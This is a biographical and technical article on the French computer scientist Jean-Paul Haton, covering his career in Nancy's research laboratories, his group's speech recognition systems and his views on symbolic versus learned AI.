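# Jean-Paul Haton: speech recognition and artificial intelligence in Nancy

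## Training, laboratories and offices in Nancy

Jean-Paul Haton is a French computer scientist known for his work on speech recognition and artificial intelligence. He trained as a physicist and began working on speech recognition in the late 1960s in Nancy, in eastern France. He joined the city's computer scientists in the mid-1970s. There he built a research group on pattern recognition and artificial intelligence, from which four separate teams formed in 1998. He is now professor emeritus at the Université de Lorraine.

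*Intelligences artificielles* (Haton, Haton and Haton, 2026) defines artificial intelligence (AI) as a machine's capacity to carry out tasks that otherwise require human intelligence. Pattern recognition is the part of AI that assigns a signal, an image or a set of measurements to one of several classes, for example a pen stroke to a letter, or a heart trace to "normal" or "abnormal". A typical system captures the signal with a microphone or camera, reduces it to a series of numbers, then compares those numbers with models learned beforehand to pick a class. Automatic speech recognition applies this to the voice, turning a recorded signal into the words spoken. *La reconnaissance automatique de la parole* (Haton, 2009) dates the first recogniser of spoken digits, a machine made entirely of wired circuits, to about 1950.

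In France, the agrégation is a competitive state examination for teaching posts, mainly in secondary schools, and many future academics take it. The thèse d'État was the long senior doctorate that led to a professorship, until a 1984 reform replaced it. The CNRS, the national centre for scientific research, employs full-time researchers, recognises university laboratories and provides them with resources. INRIA, the national research institute for computer science and automation, grew out of IRIA, which the French state planned in 1966 as part of a programme to give the country its own computer industry.

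### A physicist takes up speech

According to *Présentation de Jean-Paul Haton* (Dubaux, 2024), an introduction to a talk Haton gave at the Lorraine academy of sciences, he attended the École normale supérieure de Saint-Cloud, one of the selective state colleges that prepared teachers, and passed the agrégation in physics. From 1967 he worked in Nancy's electricity and automation laboratory, where he helped to set up a system that *L'informatique universitaire à Nancy* (Créhange and Haton, 2014) describes as one of the very few at the time that recognised words in real time. The same publication gives the fullest account of his career. Its second author, Marie-Christine Haton, is his wife and frequent collaborator, so its judgements of his importance are not independent, but other documents support much of its chronology.

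In his thesis, *Contribution à l'analyse, la paramétrisation et la reconnaissance automatique de la parole* (1974), Haton dates the first recognition experiments to around 1968 and credits M. Lamotte, a CNRS researcher, with starting the laboratory's speech group. The group's first device was a "learning matrix", a grid of connections whose weights are adjusted during training, based on a design that the German engineer Karl Steinbuch had described in 1961. The group simulated it on a computer and then built it as an electronic circuit, but abandoned it because it was too rigid to cope with the variations in even a single speaker's voice.

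This abandoned machine may explain a puzzling reference in the 2026 book. Haton and colleagues write there that researchers dropped the single-layer perceptron, the simplest neural network, at the end of the 1960s because it can separate classes only where a straight line or a plane will divide them. They cite "Haton, 1969" for this. The thesis bibliography lists at least three papers from that year that he co-signed: a note in the proceedings of the French Academy of Sciences, a paper for a congress on medical electronics held in Nancy in July, and an article in the journal *Automatisme*. The note and the congress paper both report the simulated learning matrix, a close relative of the perceptron, and either would fit the subject. But Lamotte is the first author of both, and neither title mentions the perceptron. The book also cites "Minsky, 1969", Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's study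 of the perceptron's limits, for the same decline in interest, so the reference to Haton may also be a mistake.

Haton defended the thesis, for the degree of doctor of physical sciences, on 8 January 1974. In its introduction he warned that speech recognition researchers risk spreading themselves too thin across acoustics, electronics, phonetics, linguistics and physiology. Most of the work dealt with sound, but the last part dealt with language. It used statistics on which speech sounds follow one another in French, and a rudimentary grammar for spoken commands to machine tools. This was close to the main interest of Nancy's computer scientists, whose leader, Claude Pair, sat on the jury. Créhange and Haton write that Pair noticed him, and that he then moved to the computing community and became a professor. The Saras Institute, an American project on the history of speech technology, dates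 the professorship from 1974.

### Syntax meets the microphone

The community he joined had begun by working on quite different problems. Computing at the university began in 1957, when Jean Legras, a specialist in numerical calculation, obtained an IBM calculator that his assistant programmed by plugging wires into a board. Pair, a mathematics teacher who had attended the courses, made the subject more theoretical. According to Lescanne's *La science informatique en Lorraine* (1996), researchers in those years studied how to write programs and how to compile them, that is, translate them from a language people can read into one the machine can execute. The Nancy team's first product was a compiler for the language Algol 60, which it developed on a computer in Metz that was available only on certain nights.

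The team moved further into the theory of syntax because its equipment was weak and its members had trained in mathematics. A compiler receives a program as a string of symbols and has to recover its tree structure, much as a grammarian parses a sentence. The CNRS recognised the team as an associated research group in 1973. The group then became the Centre de recherche en informatique de Nancy (CRIN), in 1976 according to Créhange and Haton and in 1977 according to Lescanne. It had about 70 members by 1977.

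Syntax connected the laboratory's work on images and speech. Roger Mohr, a young researcher there, was preparing a thesis on the recognition of drawn shapes. In a 1993 recollection that Créhange and Haton reprint, Mohr explains that Pair had asked him to study formal languages for describing shapes, and that the result stayed theoretical, with some algorithms, proofs and examples but no program. Haton, who had just arrived, pushed him to go further, having sensed that "non-canonical" parsing could help with spoken language. Such parsing need not work through its input strictly from the beginning, which suits speech because a machine may identify a word in the middle of a sentence reliably before it can identify the first. Mohr's account carries some weight because he credits a colleague with giving direction to his own field. Lescanne, also a member of the laboratory, independently traces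 both the image work and the later speech and dialogue teams back to the study of syntax.

Speech and images thus became a single theme, pattern recognition, within a laboratory of programming theorists. CRIN's own computer had 64 kilobytes of memory, half of it reserved for the system, and researchers booked it around the clock. The speech researchers added equipment that the theorists did not need, including a pitch detector that one user advised colleagues to rest when it got too hot.

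### The RFIA group and its four successors

The theme later widened to artificial intelligence and knowledge engineering, and the group took the name RFIA, for *Reconnaissance des formes et intelligence artificielle*. No single founding date stands out, but the name came into use between 1979 and 1988. In 1979 Haton and Sanchez still signed *Un outil expérimental pour le décodage acoustico-phonétique de la parole continue* as members of CRIN's "signal processing and pattern recognition" team, although they already described their method as one of an artificial intelligence type. Divoux (1988) thanked the "RFIA team" in the preface to a doctoral thesis completed under Haton's direction.

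Two statements about Haton credit the wrong laboratory. Haton and colleagues write that he created RFIA within LORIA and INRIA, but RFIA was at least nine years old when the CNRS, INRIA and the three Nancy universities formed LORIA in 1997 as CRIN's successor. On its author page, *Jean-Paul Haton*, the publisher Dunod writes that he headed AI research at LORIA for forty years. That is impossible for LORIA alone, though he could believably have led one continuous line of research for that long if the period includes CRIN. It would then have to start in the mid-1970s, when the theme was still pattern recognition and did not yet include AI under that name.

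Regional politics also helped the group grow. In April 1984 a crisis in the Lorraine steel industry led to violent demonstrations, and the government looked for something to offer the region. CRIN's director, Jean-Claude Derniame, had proposed the year before that INRIA come to Nancy, and INRIA-Lorraine opened in December 1984 as the institute's fourth research unit. Créhange and Haton write that Haton chaired its project committee from the start and was responsible for setting up the first teams shared with CRIN. The Saras Institute gives his term as 1987 to 1992. He may have begun the work when the unit opened and received a formal mandate in 1987, but neither source explains the difference. When Prime Minister Jacques Chirac came for the inauguration, the speech researcher Jean-Marie Pierrel demonstrated a machine that analysed and recognised the sentence Chirac had just spoken into the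 microphone.

By 1990 CRIN had about 200 members, nearly half of them in four teams that INRIA also recognised. *Mieux connaître les débuts de l'informatique universitaire à Nancy* (Créhange and Haton, 2020) places pattern recognition and AI under perception and reasoning, one of the laboratory's six broad themes in the 1990s.

Then the group divided. Inria Alumni's *L'intelligence artificielle* (2024), a notice from the institute's network of former members, has Haton leading RFIA in the late 1980s and the 1990s and four teams emerging from it in 1998:

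- MAIA worked on autonomous intelligent machines, including robots that plan and make decisions.
- CORTEX studied neural networks modelled on the brain.
- PAROLE, the French for "speech", continued the work on analysing and recognising the voice.
- ORPAILLEURS, "gold panners", looked for ways to extract knowledge from large collections of data.

Inria Alumni also credits the group with starting Nancy's activity in language processing, robotics and human-machine interfaces, fields in which the INRIA centre there still works. The name RFIA seems to have remained in use after the division. The Saras Institute, in a note written around the time of an interview with Haton in September 2005, still describes him as head of a department of pattern recognition and artificial intelligence at LORIA. Either the department continued to exist above the new teams or the note repeated an older biography.

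### National posts

According to the Saras Institute, Haton directed the national working group on man-machine communication from 1982 to 1993. This was a coordinated research programme, a French arrangement that links laboratories in different cities around one subject without merging them. CRIN hosted the programme, which had begun under the narrower title of spoken communication. Haton's own group broadened in much the same way, from the voice signal to communication between people and computers.

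He later held a chair at the Institut universitaire de France, which reduces selected professors' teaching to give them more time for research. Dubaux gives the chair's title as "computer modelling of perceptual and cognitive processes" and says that Haton created it. The Saras Institute says he chaired a "committee" on that subject, evidently a mistranslation. The publisher Dunod calls it the institute's first chair in AI. The subject fits, although the title does not mention AI, and the claim that it was the first rests on Dunod's word.

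His part in AFIA, the French association for artificial intelligence, is less well documented. AFIA (2002) named him in its April bulletin in a group of nine that included Alain Colmerauer, a creator of the programming language Prolog, and the AI pioneer Jacques Pitrat. LORIA's *Distinctions*, Haton's own list of honours, lists him as an honorary member. This is good evidence that he had standing in the association, but not that he held office in it.

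Haton directed the regional research cluster that brought together computing, automation, electronics and mathematics, succeeding Jean-Pierre Finance, a former head of CRIN. In the 1990s he sat on the small committee that supervised IDIAP (1997), a Swiss institute working on machine learning, speech and vision. He attended the 1993 session of the Institut des hautes études de défense nationale, where civilians and officers study defence policy together. From 2016 to 2023 he was the Université de Lorraine's scientific integrity officer.

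### Honours and the size of the work

In 1991 the IEEE, the international engineers' association, elected Haton a Fellow "for leadership in and contributions to automatic speech recognition". The year comes from the bibliographic database entry *Jean Paul Haton*, and the citation matches the one in his own list. The International Association for Pattern Recognition (IAPR) made him a Fellow for "contributions to speech recognition". ECCAI, the European association for artificial intelligence, also made him a Fellow. The French acoustical society awarded him its silver medal, and the University of Geneva gave him an honorary doctorate. With Marie-Christine Haton he also won a prize for SIRENE, a system for training the voices of people with impaired hearing. The surviving citations honour his work on speech rather than AI in general.

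He has belonged to the Lorraine academy of sciences since 2010. Dubaux, in an introduction that is the only source for the claim, also describes him as a member of the Royal Academy of Belgium. LORIA's list does not include the Belgian academy, but this is weak evidence against his membership because the list is undated and also omits the Lorraine academy.

Counts of Haton's publications differ, but they can all be right. The Saras Institute put the total at over 250 around 2005, and Dubaux put it at over 300 books and articles in 2024. The database lists at least 162 papers from 1976 to 2022. Its record of his work starts two years after his thesis, so it misses all the early papers in the thesis bibliography, some of which appeared in journals of acoustics and automation. A rise of about fifty items in nineteen years is also plausible, since his database entry shows several conference papers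 a year until 2008.

The biographical notes from 2005 and 2024 both credit Haton with supervising over 80 doctoral theses, including some supervised jointly. He may have taken on few new students between those years, or the later figure may have been copied from an older source. Even 80 theses would average about 2.6 a year between his appointment in 1974 and 2005, which makes sense for the head of a large group who shared supervision with its senior members.

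His emeritus title appears under both Henri Poincaré University and the Université de Lorraine, but it refers to the same post. The University of Nancy 1, where he defended his thesis, was later renamed Henri Poincaré, and in 2012 it merged with the other universities of Nancy and Metz to form the Université de Lorraine. He has kept working since, and in December 2024 he spoke to the Lorraine academy about that year's Nobel prizes in physics and chemistry, which both rewarded work on neural networks or their use.

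## How his group taught machines to recognise speech

Mariani's review article *Reconnaissance automatique de la parole* lists the lack of spaces between spoken words first among the reasons why speech is hard for a machine. Speakers also prepare each sound while they are still making the one before it, so the same phoneme (an elementary sound of a language, such as the /p/ in "pin") takes a different acoustic form in different words. Voices differ, and recordings of one person vary with speed, mood, a cold, the microphone or the noise in the room. The machine must still place a man's "a" closer to a child's "a", recorded in another word on another microphone, than to an "o" spoken by the same man in the same sentence.

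At the end of the 1960s researchers turned to a smaller problem, recognising a vocabulary of 20 to 50 words from one speaker who paused briefly after each word. The user first spoke every word once, and the machine stored each recording as a reference, typically as 8 to 20 numbers for every hundredth of a second. It then compared each new word with all the references and chose the nearest.

### Stretching one word to fit another

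Nobody says a word twice at exactly the same pace. A speaker may draw out one vowel and leave the rest unchanged, so stretching the whole recording evenly does not help. Dynamic time warping solves this by letting one recording wait while the other moves on. Let d(i,j) be the difference between moment i of the first recording and moment j of the second. The smallest total difference up to that pair of moments is then

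D(i,j) = d(i,j) + min[D(i−1,j), D(i,j−1), D(i−1,j−1)]

Single numbers are enough to show how it works. Take A = (2,5,3) and B = (2,2,5,4), with d as the absolute difference. Starting from the top left, the computer fills in this table of D:

| | B: 2 | B: 2 | B: 5 | B: 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A: 2** | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| **A: 5** | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| **A: 3** | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The bottom right cell holds the total, 1. The path to it is (1,1), (1,2), (2,3), (3,4). The 2 in A matches both 2s in B, the 5s match, and pairing 3 with 4 adds 1. Matching the first three values position by position would give a total of 0 + 3 + 2 = 5 and leave the last value of B unmatched. Mariani gives a variant that counts d twice on a diagonal step and divides the total by the combined length of the two words, so that the result favours neither diagonal steps nor short words.

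Haton's group adapted a method developed elsewhere. Mariani credits the Soviet researchers Vintsuk and Slutsker with first applying dynamic programming to speech at the end of the 1960s. Haton, in *Development and Application of Automatic Speech Recognition*, credits the USSR and Japan, citing papers from 1970 and 1971. His group's version needed less computation because it looked for a locally good alignment instead of guaranteeing the best one overall. On an eight-bit microprocessor, with only three frequency filters, it recognised the ten digits in about a second. The full system had 15 filters and reached 95 to 99% accuracy on vocabularies of up to 100 words. These figures are good for the period, but they are for the easy case of isolated words from a single speaker, and Haton does not state how many recordings they are based on.

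Haton and Olivier Morel extended the method to French postal codes, which people say as continuous runs of two or three digits. The program first cut the signal into digits where the energy, voicing or spectrum changed, then matched each piece. A wrong cut spoils the matching, a weakness that recurred in much of the group's later work.

### SIRENE

The Hatons also used the word matcher in SIRENE (*Système interactif pour la rééducation vocale des enfants non-entendants*), a voice-training system for deaf children that they developed from 1974. Deaf children cannot hear their own voices, so the system displays them on a screen. Marie-Christine Haton's thesis, *Contribution à l'éducation vocale assistée par ordinateur* (1985), which her husband supervised, describes a prototype on a minicomputer with one screen for the child and another for the teacher.

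Some exercises train pitch, loudness and rhythm by having the child try to reproduce the curve of what the teacher has just said. Others display the frequencies of single sounds, or an estimate of the shape of the vocal tract. The last group uses word recognition, for instance to steer an object through a maze with spoken commands. Dynamic time warping suits these word exercises because deaf speakers' rhythm and durations can vary a great deal.

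The system could give specific advice on words such as *chapeau* (hat), *chabot* (a small fish) and *chameau* (camel), which differ in the sounds /p/, /b/ and /m/. These sounds look almost the same on the lips. In one example the child had to say *chabot*, but the recording was closer to *chameau* (a distance of 37) than to *chabot* (45). SIRENE then displayed the advice that one should be able to say *chabot* while holding one's nose, because only /m/ sends air through the nose.

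Marie-Christine Haton writes that SIRENE was the first system to use automatic recognition to encourage the pronunciation of words. Marie-Madeleine Dutel, a speech therapist, tested an early version over a year with three groups: hearing-impaired pupils at a special primary school, hearing-impaired pupils in an ordinary secondary class, and hearing children of foreign origin who were learning French. None was profoundly deaf or younger than eight, so the trial left out some of the children the system might have helped most. The children enjoyed the exercises and improved on particular points after a few sessions. Marie-Christine Haton adds that they progressed more than with traditional methods for the same effort by the therapist, but she gives no comparative figures and acknowledges that she could not measure lasting effects. The couple worked on speech training for a long time, and *Jean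 Paul Haton* lists joint papers on it from 1999 and 2001.

### MYRTILLE and the weather

Storing a reference for every possible sentence is impractical, so from 1974 the group added knowledge of grammar and meaning. MYRTILLE I, completed in 1975, handled the restricted French of a dialogue with a telephone exchange. Its grammar was so strict that a parser could predict which words might come next, and the program only had to check those words against the sound. Jean-Marie Pierrel defined and built both this system and its successor. His thesis, Pierrel (1981), *Etude et mise en oeuvre de contraintes linguistiques en compréhension automatique*, is about the two systems. Haton was one of its reviewers.

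MYRTILLE II aimed at freer French within a single subject, questions to a weather database. Haton dates its start to 1977 in one paper and to 1975 in another, *MYRTILLE II*, which describes how it worked:

1. The program samples the voice 10,000 times a second and examines overlapping windows of 30 milliseconds. From the energy, the length of the wave and the rate at which it crosses zero, it cuts the signal into segments of about one phoneme.
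2. A tree of small tests identifies each segment. Each test computes only the measurements it needs and returns several weighted candidates, either phonemes or further tests. Haton had developed this stage with Claude Sanchez.
3. A supervisor program proposes words and checks them against the phonemes. At every step it selects the source of the next proposal: grammar, meaning or sound. The dictionary includes common changes in pronunciation, such as the liaisons between French words.
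4. The grammar takes the form of a network whose branches are words or smaller networks. Procedures at the junctions change what may follow according to meaning and context.
5. An interpreter converts the sentence into a database query. If the sentence is ambiguous, it generates a question for the user.

After training on one speaker, a preliminary version recognised questions such as whether it was raining in Nancy. It also recognised a longer question about whether the risk of small patches of black ice in the morning would persist the next day in the Nancy region. The group had not yet tested the interpreter, and Haton gives examples but no success rate.

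The United States had run a larger programme of the same kind from 1971 to 1976, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words. Mariani writes that at least one of its systems met the targets, but that the systems needed too much computing power for industry to adopt them. One of the main conclusions was that recognition of individual sounds had to improve first.

### Copying an expert's eye

Haton's group approached that problem by studying François Lonchamp, a phonetician who could read speech from a spectrogram, a picture of the energy at each frequency over time. The researchers watched him decode spectrograms and turned his reasoning into rules for an expert system called APHODEX. Dominique Fohr wrote his 1986 thesis on APHODEX, and Noëlle Carbonell also worked on the system.

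One rule covers the "velar pinch", a pattern in the formants, which are the resonances that appear as dark bands in a spectrogram. If the second and third formants of an /a/ draw together at its end and a concentrated burst of sound follows, the next consonant is probably /k/ or /g/. The rule gives both consonants a score of 9 on a scale from −10 (certainly false) to +10 (certainly true). The program outputs a lattice of possible phonemes, from which later stages select a plausible sentence.

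*Décodage acoustico-phonétique*, completed in 1989 by Haton, Anne Bonneau and colleagues, reports results for a system that did not adapt to the speaker. For ten men, the first stage found 86% of the stops (such as /p/ and /t/), 86% of the fricatives (such as /f/ and /s/) and 91% of the vowels. Identifying the exact phoneme was harder. For four men, the full system identified about 81% of the /p/ sounds but only 47% of the /l/ and 37% of the French /r/ sounds. The researchers attributed the weak scores to gaps in the rules. Bonneau and Fohr also found a way to estimate the relative length of a speaker's vocal tract from a single vowel, which cut the variation between speakers' vowels by about half.

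Each new rule might contradict the existing ones, so Yves Laprie proposed storing "phonetic triplets", descriptions of a sound together with its transitions from and to the neighbouring sounds. About 1,750 triplets cover 75% of a large French corpus. But someone had to draw each triplet on a spectrogram with a mouse, and an expert then had to select the relevant features. The team described the full task as gigantic and limited its test to about 500 triplets.

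Two other methods from the group relied less on an expert. Frédéric Alexandre and Frédéric Guyot based a neural network on the neuroscientist Yves Burnod's model of the brain's cortical columns. The network subdivides its units whenever it fails to distinguish two sounds. After seven examples of each fricative from one speaker, it recognised 48 of 50 fricatives in continuous speech, and 47 after a single example of each. It scored 99% on four isolated vowels and 87% on seven, but the researchers warned that such rates depend heavily on the vowels chosen. Yifan Gong's method measures how closely the signal resembles each phoneme at each instant, then searches for the best sequence, without cutting the signal into segments. It needed only about 20 training sentences per speaker.

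### Probabilities learned from recordings

In *Acoustic-Phonetic Decoding* (1992), Haton still called the step from sound to phonemes a major bottleneck. Statistical models offered a way past it, because they do not have to settle on the phonemes before considering the words. They choose the words W that maximise

P(X|W) P(W)

where X is the recorded signal. P(X|W) is the probability of that signal if the speaker said W, and P(W) is the probability that anyone would say W at all. Suppose one sentence gives the signal a probability of 0.03 and a rival gives it 0.02, but the rival is ten times as common, at 0.01 against 0.001. The products are 0.00003 and 0.0002, so the rival wins although it fits the sound less well.

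André-Obrecht (2022), in *L'aventure de l'IA au service de la reconnaissance automatique de la parole*, explains how the two parts work. For P(W), the computer uses a large body of text to count how often each word follows the few words before it. For P(X|W), it uses hidden Markov models, which represent each phoneme as a short chain of states, usually three. At each step, the model either stays in the same state or moves on, with a certain probability. Each state has its own probabilities of producing particular acoustic measurements. The states are called "hidden" because only the measurements are observable. The model can stay longer in a state when speech is slow, which lets it handle changes of pace. Chaining phoneme models gives word models, and chaining those gives sentence models. The Baum-Welch algorithm estimates the models' probabilities from recordings, and the Viterbi algorithm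 finds the most probable path through the states for a new recording.

The decisive advantage of such systems was that they improved with more data and faster computers, without more work by phoneticians. A French system from LIMSI, the laboratory near Paris that Mariani directed, shows the difference in scale. By 2005 it used 23,000 phoneme models, each for a sound in a particular context, much like Laprie's triplets. LIMSI trained them on 190 hours of recordings, and the language model on 500 million words of text. The system got 10.7% of words wrong on ten hours of radio news. Some fifteen years earlier, Mariani had already reported that methods trained on speech databases clearly beat those built on expert knowledge in comparative tests.

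In a 1989 article, Haton's group ranked hidden Markov models among the best available, objecting only that a purely mathematical model leaves no place for explicit phonetic knowledge. The objection was partly right because, as André-Obrecht points out, specialists still had to supply the phonemes, pronunciation variants and liaisons. But hidden Markov models gave better results, which mattered more, and Haton later regretted that learned models had eclipsed research on knowledge.

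The Nancy group had worked on both approaches at once. In 1987 Jean-François Mari, Abdelaziz Kriouile and Haton published work on combining Markov models with phonetic rules. In the 1990s they published work on "second-order" models, in which the next state depends on the previous two. From 1994 Gong and Haton developed another statistical approach, stochastic trajectory models, with Mohamed Afify, Olivier Siohan and Irina Illina, and tested it on noisy speech. Kamel Smaïli, Imed Zitouni, David Langlois and Armelle Brun worked with Haton on language models, and Christophe Cerisara and Sébastien Demange worked with him on speech partly masked by noise.

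### Foreign accents and doubtful words

A statistical model trained on native speakers fails on accents missing from its training data. This mattered to HIWIRE, a European project on voice commands for aircraft pilots, who speak English whatever their mother tongue. In *Amélioration des Performances des Systèmes Automatiques de Reconnaissance de la Parole*, Bouselmi, Fohr and colleagues (2007) used recordings of 31 French, 20 Greek, 20 Italian and 10 Spanish speakers. Each read 100 English sentences built from a 134-word vocabulary.

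The method runs two recognisers on the same recording. One marks where each English phoneme should occur, and the other transcribes the recording in the phonemes of the speaker's own language. The program learns the usual substitutions by comparing the phonemes that overlap in time. French speakers, for example, tend to replace the vowel of "my" with two separate French vowels. The program then adds the French sounds to the English phoneme's Markov model as an alternative path, so that either pronunciation counts as correct.

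A second refinement takes account of spelling, because people reading a foreign language often pronounce the letters as they would at home. One Italian read "minus" with an Italian *i* and *u*. The researchers tested each speaker with substitutions learned only from the others of the same origin, and compared the results with a standard technique that adapts the models to the individual voice. The table gives the average percentage of wrong words, first when the program accepted only valid pilot commands and then when any word could follow any other:

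| System | Valid commands only | Any word order |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 7.3 | 40.0 |
| Sound substitutions | 4.8 | 26.0 |
| Substitutions and spelling | 5.0 | 24.0 |
| Adaptation to the speaker | 5.1 | 32.2 |
| Substitutions and adaptation | 3.3 | 22.2 |
| All three | 3.4 | 20.1 |

The substitutions removed about a third of the errors in both conditions and did at least as well as adapting to the individual speaker. Spelling helped only without the strict grammar. The small vocabulary and read speech limit how far the figures apply to ordinary conversation. A 20% error rate with free word order would still be too high for a cockpit.

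The method also requires knowing the speaker's mother tongue. Bouselmi, Fohr and colleagues tried to detect it automatically in the same 81 speakers in *Discriminative Phoneme Sequences Extraction for Non-Native Speaker's Origin Classification* (2007). Their program looks for sequences of up to three phonemes that are at least four times as frequent in one group as in any other, then combines the evidence from all those it finds in a person's speech. It correctly identified the origin of 96.3% of speakers, or 78 of the 81, compared with 84% for the best alternative they tried. The 96.3% figure is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers left each test speaker out when selecting the sequences but had already adapted the acoustic models to all 81 speakers. They called the results preliminary.

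Joseph Razik, whose thesis Haton supervised with Odile Mella, studied how far to trust each word a recogniser produces. Such "confidence measures" can flag probable mistakes, but the best ones needed the complete sentence, which made them too slow for live subtitles. According to Razik's page *研究* ("Research"), he devised one kind that is calculated during recognition and another that examines only the neighbourhood of a word. On broadcast news recordings from the ESTER evaluation campaign, the second kind performed almost as well as the whole-sentence method, with a delay of less than a second. Using a measure of the first kind to guide recognition reduced the word error rate by only about 1%. Razik also reports that one of the measures helped hard-of-hearing children understand transcribed lessons.

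### Deep networks

Haton co-wrote two books called *Reconnaissance automatique de la parole*, published in 1991 and 2006. The second, written with colleagues including Cerisara, Fohr, Laprie and Smaïli, covered statistical, neural and symbolic methods. Within a few years, neural networks had become central to the field. They had been used for speech since the 1980s, but computers could train only small ones. These were poor at handling how speech unfolds over time, a difficulty Haton's group had noted in 1989.

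André-Obrecht explains that from about 2010, networks with six to ten hidden layers took over the part of the Markov model that scores the acoustic measurements. "End-to-end" networks then replaced the whole chain with one model that learns to turn the signal directly into text. They left even less for a phonetician to specify. By 2022 recognisers could handle vocabularies of 600,000 words, compared with about 1,000 in the 1970s.

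In an article for the engineering encyclopedia *Techniques de l'Ingénieur*, Haton judged that machines had come close to human performance in recognising speech but still understood very little. He was describing systems that combined Markov models with deep networks and preceded today's conversational assistants, so his view of their understanding may not apply to the systems of 2026.

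## What he means by intelligence, and where he sees the limits of AI

Haton spent much of his career on symbolic AI, in which a program reasons over knowledge that people have written out, and he judges today's learned models from that background. His symbolic work included APHODEX, the rule-based reader of spectrograms, and research that had little to do with speech. The database entry *Jean Paul Haton* lists a 1988 book called *Expert systems* and at least eight papers from 1988 to 1998 on programs that reason about time, work with hypotheses that may prove false, or must answer before a deadline.

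### Rules that a doctor can read

An expert system imitates a specialist in one field. The first, Dendral, dates from the second half of the 1960s, and the medical program MYCIN soon followed. Prade and Haton (2022), in *L'œuvre scientifique de Jacques Pitrat (1934-2019)*, explain that such systems usually keep general knowledge, in the form of if-then rules, strictly apart from the facts of the case. A third part, the inference engine, applies the rules to the facts. Two simplified medical rules show how this works:

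1. If the patient has a fever and a stiff neck, then meningitis is possible.
2. If meningitis is possible and nothing suggests raised pressure in the skull, then recommend a lumbar puncture.

A doctor enters "fever" and "stiff neck". Rule 1 applies, so the engine adds "meningitis is possible" to the facts. Rule 2 has one condition left to settle, so the program prompts the doctor for signs of raised pressure. If the doctor wonders why, the program can display rule 2 and the step that led to it. A specialist who disagrees with a rule can correct it without changing the engine.

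Haton presented *Knowledge-based Expert Systems* (1988) at the Cardiostim conference in Monte Carlo. He said the main advantages of these systems included that developers can build up the knowledge piece by piece and that the system can explain its reasoning. He also discussed their drawbacks and the problem of acquiring knowledge from the expert, which made his group's work on spectrograms so laborious.

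Large sets of rules raise a further problem, because many rules may apply at once. Jacques Pitrat, the first French researcher in AI, wanted programs to have "metaknowledge", or knowledge about how to use knowledge. Suzanne Pinson's Credex, for example, used "metarules" to guide its use of the rules for assessing the risk of lending to a company. Pitrat had come to doubt that humans could develop AI without its help, so he intended his last system, CAIA, to become an artificial AI researcher. Prade and Haton admire the coherence of this work and describe Pitrat as a supporter of strong AI. But they judge CAIA closer to a very good problem solver than to a human brain, and point out that its "consciousness" meant only the ability to examine its own operation and learn from failures.

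Their account of chess anticipates Haton's later complaint about AI. Pitrat's 1977 program planned much as a human player does, and could find combinations more than twenty single moves deep while examining only natural continuations. Yet IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov twenty years later mainly through computing power.

### Four capacities and two kinds of AI

In *Intelligences artificielles*, Haton and colleagues do not try to settle what intelligence is. For the purposes of AI they treat it as a set of sensory, motor and cognitive capacities, and cite a 1989 publication by Haton for the list:

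- forming concepts of the real world, so as to build a mental model of it
- learning
- applying knowledge to different situations to solve problems
- communicating

Haton has not always used the same list. *Introduction to Artificial Intelligence* (Haton, 2021) lists memorisation, the structuring of knowledge, perception, reasoning, decision-making, learning and dialogue. Both lists take the same approach, which is practical because a machine can have each capacity to some degree, so nobody has to decide first whether it "really" thinks.

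AI also does not have to work like a brain. Some AI techniques are abstract mathematics, and those that borrow from the brain usually change the original a great deal. The book's best illustration is a geometry program that IBM funded in 1959. Given a triangle ABC with equal angles at B and C, the program had to prove that the sides AB and AC are equal. It compared the triangle with its mirror image, ACB. The two have the same angles and the same base, so they are identical, and AB must equal AC. The proof surprised people because it was simpler than those in textbooks of the time.

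Haton and colleagues distinguish weak AI from strong AI. Weak AI, which they equate with the English term "narrow AI", matches or beats people only in the restricted field its makers trained it for. Strong or general AI would learn complex tasks in very different fields and reason about varied subjects from experience. They say self-awareness, awareness of the surrounding world and emotions are basic components of strong AI.

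Adding emotion causes a problem because none of the four capacities requires it, so a machine could have all four in full and still fall short of strong AI. The two terms also leave out a system that has broad abilities but feels nothing, which is how many people would describe a current chatbot.

### A history of successes and doubts

The book's first chapter is called "AI, a history of successes and doubts", and many of the doubts come from forecasts. At the Dartmouth meeting of 1956, young American researchers conjectured that people could describe every aspect of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The chapter dates the term "artificial intelligence" to that meeting, whereas Prade and Haton trace it to the funding application of the year before. Early programs proved theorems of logic, and optimism was high. In 1965 Herbert Simon predicted that by 1985 machines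 would be able to do every task a person does. In 1970 Marvin Minsky predicted general intelligence at the human level in less than ten years. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", admitted half a century after the Dartmouth meeting that AI was harder than they had thought.

Neural networks had a similar rise and fall. In 1958 the *New York Times* hailed Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, an electronic device with physical wires between its "neurons", as the first machine to think like a human being. Interest declined around 1970 and returned only with networks of several layers and the rediscovery of an algorithm for training them. After 2000, computers became powerful and cheap enough to train models on very large collections of data, and systems set new records year after year in speech recognition, vision and other fields.

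Forecasters have also been too pessimistic. Haton and colleagues recall that until 2000 even the most optimistic expected a machine to need several more decades to beat humans at go. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the best players within twenty years. The book reports widely differing opinions on strong AI. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the physicist Roger Penrose thought it would never exist, while many others expect it, with predictions ranging from 10 to 100 years. Haton returned to this history in a 2024 article for the online magazine *Interstices*.

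### "Retain without understanding"

At the end of the chapter the tone becomes personal, and the three authors confess to a frustration. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Systems that learn from data, whether neural or statistical, perform remarkably well.
2. These systems "retiennent sans comprendre" (retain without understanding) and often cannot explain their reasoning. Their strength is the brute force of the data.
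3. Earlier researchers, whose computers were too weak for brute force, had to model human intelligence and tried to give the machine a kind of understanding of its world. That research is still relevant.
4. The future of AI therefore lies in pursuing it further and in coupling the different approaches.

Haton told the Lorraine academy in December 2024 that the program AlphaFold proposes a protein's shape much faster than earlier methods, though not perfectly, according to Dubaux's record of his answers.

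The second premise makes two claims, and the one about explanation is the stronger. A phone recognises its owner's face using millions or billions of connection weights, none of which represents a reason that a person could read. A chatbot will write an explanation on request, but nothing guarantees that it describes how the answer was computed. This matters a great deal in medicine, because a doctor can't challenge a billion weights the way they can challenge rule 1 above.

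However, an inability to explain does not prove a lack of understanding. Human experts often cannot say how they reach a conclusion, which is why Haton's group had to watch a phonetician at work to extract his rules. Nor does an explanation prove understanding, since a medical expert system can print every rule it used without understanding what a fever is.

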